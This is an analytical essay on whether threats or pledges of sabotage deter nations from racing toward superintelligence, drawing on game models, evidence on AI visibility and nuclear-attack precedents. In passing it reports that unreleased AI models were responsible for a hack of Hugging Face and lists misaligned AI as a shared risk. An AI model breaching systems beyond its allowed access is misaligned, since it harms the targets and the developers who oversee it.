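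With good visibility and *t* at 0.9, the gain is 8.7. If *c* is 10, the threat turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, which makes restraint possible. A mutual pledge that cut *t* to 0.1 would raise the gain to 18.7 and restore the prisoner's dilemma. With middling visibility, the gain is 13.5 even under the threat, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma with or without the pledge.

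The third case also has a counterpart. Let *c* be 22, so that without sabotage both countries could hold back. When visibility is bad, the threat raises the gain from accelerating to 24.9, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. The pledge lowers the gain to 20.5, so both countries could hold back again.

The two-player version supports both sides of the debate less than the one-sided model does. Restraint is possible in these examples but never guaranteed, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating. Where the threat works, each country has to be about 87% sure that the other will hold back before restraint is its better choice. Where the pledge works, it has to be 93% sure. Neither the threat nor the pledge supplies that much confidence, so both would probably need some way of checking what the other country is doing.

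### Racing over many rounds

Governments can change course as AI improves, and Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again each round until one gets AGI. In the meantime, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress.

In the simpler version, each country sticks with its first choice. Holding back is much easier when AGI seems far away. In the example where *c* is 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, both countries can hold back as long as each gains at least 1.1 more per round from restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, each must gain at least 10 more.

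Restraint might earn more if accelerating took chips away from paying customers. But accelerating seems at least as likely to produce better products along the way, in which case restraint wouldn't earn more.

In another version, the countries can respond to each other. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The prospect of this punishment can keep them restrained if AGI is likely to take many rounds and mutual restraint leaves both better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration. A country that has renounced sabotage could still punish a rival this way, since it would only be speeding up its own project.

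But it weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to punish anyone. It also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, which is also true of the threat of sabotage.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries are equally matched and agree about the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* drops the first assumption by putting one country ahead. Each country chooses between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

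When the two projects are nearly level and each fears losing more than disaster, the only stable outcome is that both race. If the gap is larger, the leader may be confident enough to pause while the laggard keeps racing for a small chance to overtake it.

This is a problem for the idea that sabotage restrains a race by erasing the leader's advantage. A laggard that sabotaged a frontrunner would narrow the gap between them, and the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are level. Even if no sabotage occurred, a frontrunner that expected it would have less reason to rely on its lead and pause.

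In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* builds on, knowing too much about a rival's progress can lead competitors to neglect safety. In the one-sided model, by contrast, dashing always becomes less attractive as the rival detects more dashes.

### A game that ends in mutual sabotage

In these models the danger is that states will race, and sabotage, if it appears at all, is a response. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which to defect is to sabotage the other. The two countries would get the most economic growth if both cooperated, but the game ends in mutual sabotage.

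Sabotage in this game is the alternative to cooperating. It doesn't have to be a response to a dash, and a country does better by choosing it even if the other cooperates. Root introduces preemptive strikes only in a later version of the game, so "sabotage" here probably means something milder than open attack. It may also include economic measures that a non-sabotage pledge would allow, in which case the result is less relevant to such a pledge.

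The game is still a useful warning to both sides. MAIM needs rivals to leave a restrained project alone, and in Root's game they don't. In the one-sided model, a rival that was as likely to attack a restrained project as a dash would make *f* equal to *d*. The formula then reduces to

*A* = *G*(1 − *dts*),

which is positive whenever *G* is positive and negative whenever *G* is negative. Sabotage that falls equally on everyone may do a great deal of damage, but it gives the state no reason to change its mind about dashing.

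A mutual pledge is also hard to sustain in this game. Both countries would gladly sign one, but each would then gain by breaking it unless it expected to be caught and punished.

Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition worse: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support restraint if AGI is far enough away and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime.

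Cooperation becomes possible in Root's final version, where the two countries face shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that don't do what their makers intended. This cooperation supports nonproliferation, and two countries could work together to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists without promising to leave each other's projects alone.

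## How visible rival progress is

In the worked model, a pledge made a dash much more likely when visibility was good and slightly less likely when it was bad. How good visibility is depends on what a government is trying to see. It might try to assess a rival's inputs (its chips, electricity and buildings), its capabilities (what its best AI systems can do), or its methods, such as how it trains those systems and how much of its research it leaves to them. It would most like to know the rival's intentions, because a restrained state and one making a dash may own the same chips and differ only in the risks they are willing to take.

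In late 2026 inputs are the easiest to observe and intentions the hardest, but inputs are becoming a worse guide to everything else.

### Chips, power and buildings

A large data center is hard to hide because satellites can photograph it and it needs a lot of electricity. For this reason, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls computing resources moderately transparent. Once governments know where a data center is, an agreement could require its operators to produce records of how they have used it.

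Without such records, a data center looks much the same whatever its chips are doing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but much of that serves cloud customers or runs systems that recommend content to users. A government that counted a rival's chips would learn how much computing power the rival could put into a rush to develop AI, but not whether it was doing so.

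Chips are also a poor guide to how advanced a model is. In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* released data about Anthropic's models that companies rarely share. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that set new records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind these models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

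A standard 2024 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. About 29,000 such chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. They would draw around 40 megawatts, a small fraction of the gigawatt or more that the largest new data centers use.

Regulators have already run into this problem. McCandlish said the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because of a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. A spy agency that watched only for enormous training runs would miss smaller projects in the same way.

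backslashN, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks this is very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, including Plan A (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replies that the claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and that the important question is how much computing power dangerous capabilities require. Nesov is right that the figures don't make chips irrelevant. But if better algorithms keep lowering the requirement, a project of any given capability will become easier to hide.

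### What the models can do

Anyone can test a model once its developer releases it, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company might do this because it considered a model too dangerous to release, but a foreign government would see only that the company had stopped releasing its best models, which would look like the start of a secret attempt to pull ahead.

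Outsiders do learn some things about unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. But the charts came out in December, so anyone who relied on them learned about the August model roughly four months late.

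OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published similar data in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand."

Rivals still have incomplete information about each other's progress. Both companies published their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Later training can make a model much more capable without changing that number. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

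### Methods and intentions

A government trying to detect an intelligence recursion would most want to know how much of a rival's research AI systems are doing. This is hard to judge even with good access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it. Foreign spies would see less of it, so they would be very unlikely to identify the week in which a recursion began.

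Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The three figures would help outsiders spot a dash, because a state making one would probably move chips from customers to research, hand more work to AI and supervise it less closely. The state could order its companies to stop publishing the figures, but a sudden stop would also be a warning.

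Governments have to infer rivals' intentions from behavior, and those intentions can change faster than anyone can build a data center. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect major breakthroughs to stay fairly public because companies lead the work, but they add that a state could use this visible commercial activity to hide military projects. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, notes that companies' timelines and incentives can differ from those of their governments. A company might therefore race toward superintelligence before its government had decided anything, and a rival would have trouble telling whether the company or the state was being reckless.

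### Missed dashes and false alarms

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers poor visibility a critical weakness of MAIM. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two errors a government could make. It could fail to notice a rival's dash to superintelligence. For example, American spies might miss China's adoption of a powerful new kind of model, and China could then reach superintelligence first. A government could also mistake harmless activity for a dash. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage Chinese projects, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service.

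Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. The first is that the MAIM proposal emphasizes chips, computing power and data centers, while progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American policymakers and developers in January 2025 because it had cost so much less than its American counterparts. Anthropic's recent figures strengthen this objection. But DeepSeek is a fairly mild example, because the company published its model. Americans misjudged a competitor's efficiency, which is much less serious than missing a secret attempt to dominate the world.

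Arnold's next reason is speed. Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival understands them.

Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many places. At least a dozen American labs, each somewhat decentralized, are developing advanced models, as are several in allied European countries. He thinks China can currently monitor its rival more easily, because security at American labs is lax. Chinese firms often release open models, which helps American analysts, but the firms are probably much harder to infiltrate. If he is right, China can target its threat of sabotage better than the United States can, so a Chinese pledge to renounce sabotage would be more likely than an American one to remove a working check on reckless racing.

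Arnold's remaining reason is that spying can cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Spies who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it, so each side will try hard to keep them out. A state might also spread false information to understate its progress, and a rival that discovered the deception would probably assume the worst.

Arnold recommends watching more indicators and setting clear thresholds for action. Extra indicators would help catch dashes, but each could also raise false alarms, which could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival starts a dash in one year out of 20, and an intelligence agency recognizes 80% of dashes and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years, which the worked model counted as good visibility. Over a century, the agency would correctly report four dashes and raise nine or ten false alarms, so only about 30% of its alarms would be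 real. A careful government would want to confirm an alarm before ordering an attack, and confirming it takes time.

### How much warning is enough

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, says that rivals must be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development in less than the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond permitted levels of AI. If spies need six weeks to discover an intelligence recursion, leaders need four to decide what to do and hackers need two to carry out the sabotage, the threat works only if the breakout time is more than 12 weeks.

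Whether a rival could act in time therefore depends largely on how long a recursion lasts. If Abecassis is right that it would take days or weeks, it would be over before the first report reached anyone who could act on it. If it takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival would usually have time.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could, given enough transparency, commit to red lines that a project would cross earlier. This would give states more time but cause more false alarms, because many restrained projects might let AI do half of their research, while few would let it do all of it.

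Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. Radar Digital reports that independent evaluators estimate OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability have not sped up to match. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects that capabilities may improve faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. If so, progress could speed up without new construction visible to satellites. The acceleration so far has happened over months, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate better than Abecassis's, but full recursion could proceed quite differently from research that people still direct.

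If a project handed its research over to AI gradually, rivals would have plenty of warning. The threat of sabotage could still fail to deter the project, because each step might seem too small to justify an attack.

States could also try to lengthen breakout times. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as the naval powers destroyed existing ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems, which would be difficult to verify.

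### Attacking without evidence

Powell's model of preventive war, described earlier, assumes that one state is getting stronger. In 2014 the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro published a model in which that state instead chooses whether to build up its military power, and its rival chooses whether to attack first. If the rival is sure to notice a buildup, the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting one, and there is peace. If the rival might miss the buildup, the state is tempted to finish it in secret. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

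A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a state loses 5 by starting a dash and gains 60 if nobody interferes. Sabotage always succeeds, and the state then loses 40 whether or not it is dashing. The rival loses 100 if a dash is undisturbed and 10 if it carries out sabotage, so it will sabotage any dash it sees.

If the rival has at least a 55% chance of seeing a dash, the state does best to hold back, and the rival can safely leave it alone. If the chance is only 30%, a state that expected to be safe whenever the rival saw nothing would dash, so the rival can't treat a lack of evidence as reassuring. In the only stable outcome, the state dashes about 14% of the time, and a rival that has seen nothing still sabotages it five times out of six. Nine in ten of these attacks made without evidence hit a state that was holding back.

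If the rival loses 2 instead of 10 by carrying out sabotage, the state dashes only about 3% of the time, but 49 out of 50 blind attacks now hit a restrained state. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

In this example, a fully believed pledge would end the blind attacks, and the state would then dash every time. The threat of attack can therefore restrain the state even when visibility is poor, as long as the rival is willing to attack on suspicion and the state would otherwise want to dash. In the worked model, bad visibility was worse than none because the rival raised false alarms over restrained projects more often than it detected dashes.

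The calculation assumes that each government knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose, and that a single attack is decisive. In practice, sabotage usually only delays a project, so a suspicious government might have to repeat it for years. Years of cyberattacks are much easier to imagine than years of missile strikes, because cyberattacks are cheap and deniable.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

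Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between AI developers. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster for everyone.

Suppose two teams have abilities between 0 and 1, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams know both abilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because the other team could overtake a more careful leader by cutting corners. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. If abilities range from 0 to 2, which makes ability more important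 than cutting corners, the chance of disaster rises from zero when neither team knows either ability to 42% when both teams know both.

Close races cause most of the danger. A team that discovers it is level with its rival abandons nearly all of its precautions. It keeps more of them when it doesn't know where it stands, because it may have a comfortable lead.

The model assumes that the teams choose once, only the winner matters and sabotage is impossible. Before choosing, the teams learn only about each other's abilities, not how careful the other is. In the debate about sabotage, visibility mostly means seeing whether a rival is being careful, so the result doesn't show that this kind of visibility is harmful. It does suggest that states should be selective about what they reveal. Evidence of safety tests and human oversight could calm a rival, while a chart showing that the two countries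 are level could make both hurry.

### Openness that exposes a state to attack

Two states may not agree to more transparency even when both would benefit from it. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why arms control is so rare, even though arms are so expensive, by arguing that an agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheaters, but the same monitoring can reveal weaknesses. As Daley summarizes their argument, a rival could exploit those weaknesses in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if one side can safely allow enough transparency to reassure the other.

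Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviets offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. They had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

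The result assumes that inspectors can't learn whether a state is complying without also learning something militarily useful. This assumption may fit AI better than it fit nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Inspecting an advanced AI model effectively would probably require access to its algorithms, its training data and the ways its owner uses it.

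Better technology might make rival progress more visible. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to prove how their owner had used them without disclosing the details of the training. But the same AI tools that help inspectors detect violations would also help them work out other secrets from the records, so a state might respond to better monitoring by allowing less of it.

### Whether a pledge would improve the view

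Visibility also depends on whether states fear sabotage, since a state that expects an attack has a reason to hide its work. A pledge that removes some of that fear might let rivals see more, because it would increase what Coe and Vaynman describe as the transparency a state can safely allow. For example, a state that expected sabotage would see a public register of every AI chip's location as a list of targets, while a state that didn't would see it mostly as a way to reassure its neighbors.

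The effect may be small at first, because a government would have to consider what might happen to the sites it listed if its rival broke the promise. Companies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to sabotage. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove information that could help other AI developers, and a pledge that still permits spying would give it no reason to stop. Most of the secrecy described in these American disclosures seems to be commercial.

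A pledge could still keep states from hiding much more of their AI work later. Barnett and Scher recommend early agreements to keep AI development from becoming secret or heavily protected, such as a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. They also suggest that a secret data center would be much less likely if the major powers started tracking all AI chips immediately. Tracking chips from the factory is easier than searching for them after a state has hidden them. Barnett and Scher warn that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust that their rivals have no undetectable projects.

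They propose these measures partly because the threat of sabotage depends on governments being able to see their rivals' progress. Openness would also make a pledge not to sabotage less risky, because a government that had made one would at least learn of a rival's dash while there was time to negotiate, strengthen its defenses or threaten sanctions.

By Anthropic's figures, a register that covered 99% of ten million chips would miss 100,000. At the rate used above, those chips could carry out about 34 training runs of 10²⁵ operations at once. The register could make a very large secret project difficult, but ruling out a smaller one would also require spies, whistleblowers and inspectors.

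The states whose cooperation matters most may be the least willing to give it. Daley thinks governments are most likely to accept mutual warning if they don't expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that does expect this has little reason to take part, because warning its rivals would reduce its advantage. A laggard might persuade the leader by pledging not to sabotage it in return for openness. The laggard would get the warning it needs and the leader would get some protection, although neither could be sure the exchange would last until the end of the race.

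### How visibility changes the effect of a pledge

In late 2026 a government can see a rival's large data centers early and its released models clearly, but has only a partial view of its unreleased models, methods and intentions. Its evidence of a possible dash is probably noisy, and Beijing's is probably better than Washington's. The table assumes that the state considering a dash mostly believes its rival's pledge not to sabotage it, and would otherwise have taken the threat of sabotage seriously.

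| What the rival can see | Likely effect of its pledge on the chance of a dash | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and early | Raises it, possibly by a lot | Sabotage would hit dashes and spare restrained projects, so the threat gave the state a good reason to hold back. |
| Clear but late | Little change, or a small fall | The rival recognizes a dash only when it can no longer stop it. Until then, the threat rewards the state for hurrying. |
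| Noisy | Raises it if dashes still attract much more sabotage than restraint does; otherwise may lower it | False alarms make restraint less safe and can push a cautious state into a dash. |
| Hidden | Little change if the rival attacks only on evidence; raises it if the rival would attack on suspicion | Without evidence, an evidence-based threat rarely applies. Blind sabotage can make a dash unprofitable, but most of it may hit restrained projects. |

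## What past attacks, non-attack pledges and war games show

No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's attempt at superintelligence. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs by states that feared the weapons a rival might build. Targets responded by holding back, speeding up or hiding their work, and often did more than one of these.

Nuclear programs are easier to identify than a dash to build advanced AI. An enrichment plant, which concentrates the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, needs specialized equipment and has few other uses, while a data center that trains AI models can also do ordinary work for a bank. Even so, attackers have struggled to judge what nuclear programs were for and how much damage their attacks had done.

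### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq, because Israel feared it would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq had continued the project despite the warning of two earlier attacks. In 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli, blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse, and in 1980 Iranian jets bombed the site.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid set off a secret nuclear weapons program where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

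The study quoted by USC Dornsife describes Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon before the raid on Osirak as "both directionless and disorganized." France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any military use. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, says Iraq wanted experience that would help if it later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors couldn't visit, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak.

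So Israel was only partly right. Iraq was keeping open the option of building a nuclear weapon but was not rushing to build one. A state that builds large data centers and trains its engineers in automated AI research would be in much the same position.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid worked, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If he is right, Israel destroyed a fairly open and harmless project, and Iraq replaced it with a secret and more dangerous one. An Israeli promise not to attack might have kept Iraq's program open for longer. But it would not have removed Saddam Hussein's reasons for wanting a bomb, so he might have started a secret program anyway, with a working reactor to learn from.

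Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor seems to have turned out better for the attacker, since Syria isn't known to have rebuilt it. One possible explanation, from Braut-Hegghammer's brief, is that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state that has barely begun may find it too expensive to start again and may struggle to find foreign suppliers. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its officials have careers and budgets invested in doing so. Attacks on programs between these two stages have mixed results.

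Braut-Hegghammer presents this as a plausible hypothesis, not an established pattern. If it also holds for AI, sabotaging projects in the United States or China could backfire. Both countries have the engineers, companies and know-how to rebuild, so they resemble the states that an attack is most likely to provoke.

### Stuxnet and the sabotage that followed

Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning at very high speed. The worm changed their speed until some broke, while sending the operators recorded readings that made everything look normal. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 and early 2010.

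For months the sabotage remained secret, and Iranian engineers had reason to suspect faulty parts, so it couldn't have served as a warning.

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, which showed Iran that its enemies could reach machines deep inside a guarded plant. Iran kept enriching uranium and installed thousands more centrifuges over the next few years. It also expanded its own hacking. American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks and for a 2012 attack that disabled about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco.

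Later sabotage had clearer effects on Iranian policy. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Later that year, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that the new site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, was meant to produce several thousand advanced centrifuges a year and that its halls might also have room for an enrichment plant.

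That November, attackers killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun. Within days, parliament voted to require more enrichment and threatened in the same law to limit inspections. After an attack cut power to Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

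Sabotage was not the only likely cause of the acceleration. The United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran was building up bargaining power for talks on restoring it. But the attacks didn't make Iran's leaders more cautious. Iran announced the 60% enrichment within days of the blackout and presented it as a response to sabotage.

The threat of open attack had already led Iran to hide part of its nuclear program. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that it had taken these precautions because of growing threats of military attack. Iran had an obvious motive to make its secrecy sound defensive, but the mountain did make the plant much harder to bomb.

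### Bombing Iran

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Three months earlier, American intelligence had publicly judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though it had accumulated a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which it could quickly enrich further. A state that stopped just short of an intelligence recursion might likewise be attacked.

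The raids did a great deal of physical damage. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate that they knocked out nearly all of the roughly 22,000 centrifuges at three sites. It is less clear how long they delayed Iran's ability to build a bomb. According to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme* (2026), American analysts thought before the raids that Iran could build one in three to six months, and afterwards that it would take nine months to a year.

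The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. After two months, the estimate was still about a year. Most of the new attacks were on conventional military targets, though Israel also hit some important nuclear facilities. Reuters points out that the unchanged estimate suggests setting Iran back much further might require destroying or removing its enriched uranium.

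That uranium, about 440 kilograms, is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and it is much easier to move than an enrichment plant. A finished AI model is similarly easy to move because it fits on a few storage drives, and its designers carry much of the remaining know-how in their heads.

A delay of about six months could matter more in AI than it has in Iran, because it could erase a small lead. Iran was not racing the countries that bombed it, both of which are thought to have had nuclear weapons for decades.

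The raids also made it much harder to see what Iran was doing, and nobody outside Iran can now say for certain where the enriched uranium is. Before the raids, the IAEA carried out hundreds of inspections a year in Iran, totalling more than 1,000 days of inspectors' work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the most recent quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

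Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began instead. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Israel and the United States believe that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain after the 2025 raids. Analysts who have studied satellite images of the site for six years can neither confirm nor rule this out (Croucher 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). The halls are thought to be at least 100 meters underground, and the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly reaches about 60 meters. President Trump was considering an attack on the site in early November.

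American officials disagreed about how much the 2025 strikes had achieved, even though American specialists had studied the sites for more than 15 years. Croucher recounts that a leaked assessment put the setback at a few months, the defense secretary said years, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years. A government that hacked a rival's training run would probably know even less about the damage, and might feel it had to attack again to be safe.

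After the bombing, Iran seemed to hold back in its actions but not in its aims. American officials believed in July 2026 that Iran had not truly restarted its nuclear program, according to Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026). Fear, damage or the war itself could explain this. But American intelligence thought that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was far more interested in a bomb than his father had been. His father had renounced nuclear weapons, and an Israeli attack killed him at the start of the 2026 war, according to the New York Times report excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026).

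Most of the intelligence about the son's views predates the war, so the war may not have changed his mind, but it did put him in charge. A campaign against a rival's AI project could similarly change who is in charge if it discredited or killed the officials who had argued for restraint.

### When states attack

Because individual cases can mislead, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Their paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, uses statistical tests to see what distinguished these cases from those in which a state left a rival's program alone.

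States were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or consider it, when they felt highly threatened by the particular country seeking the bomb. The journal version, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), lists three things that increase the sense of threat: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and sharply different foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

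Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states will accept substantial losses to stop a program they find threatening enough. This is some of the best historical evidence for MAIM's fourth premise, that a state considering a dash will believe its rivals would attack. It also weighs against the critics' claim that nobody would start a war over a data center. By Fuhrmann and Kreps's criteria, Washington would have reasons to consider sabotaging China's AI projects, because China's government is autocratic and its interests often conflict with America's.

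But their study covers programs in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria could not threaten to destroy Israel in return. The United States and China can each do terrible damage to the other, so the finding that the prospect of retaliation didn't deter attackers may not apply to them. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

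The study also mixes actual attacks with attacks that governments only discussed. That is sensible because attacks are so rare. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 brief counts only three targeted attacks on nuclear facilities outside larger campaigns against a country: the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Osirak and the Syrian reactor. But a factor that gets generals to draw up plans may not be enough to get a president to approve them.

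*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines how bombing affects nuclear proliferation. Any general conclusion has to rest on a handful of attacks, and nobody can observe what the target would have done if left alone. The hardest cases to count are those in which a government never began a nuclear program because it feared an attack. Histories of bombed reactors leave these cases out, so they may make threats look less effective than they are.

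### Drones against data centers

On March 1, 2026, during the second Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged when a drone came down nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

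Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The attack knocked out two of the Emirati region's three zones. About 60 services were down on the first day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The affected customers included banks, payment systems and food delivery companies.

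Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that Amazon warned recovery would be "prolonged." Services were still disrupted on March 11, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On March 24 Amazon confirmed a disruption in Bahrain after more drone attacks in the region, and Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) says the company was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere in the world.

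A few drones, far cheaper than the buildings they hit, caused trouble that lasted more than a week. This gives some support to MAIM's third premise, that rivals can disrupt a dash. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that data centers are large, exposed targets now has real-world evidence behind it as well as theory.

The customers could move, which is less encouraging. A bank can switch to a server in another country, and an AI developer that keeps copies of its model elsewhere can do something similar if it has enough spare chips. Moving a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips would be much harder than moving a payment system. But a government attempting a dash could take chips from other users, and a strike on a single site would probably delay the project by weeks or months without ending it.

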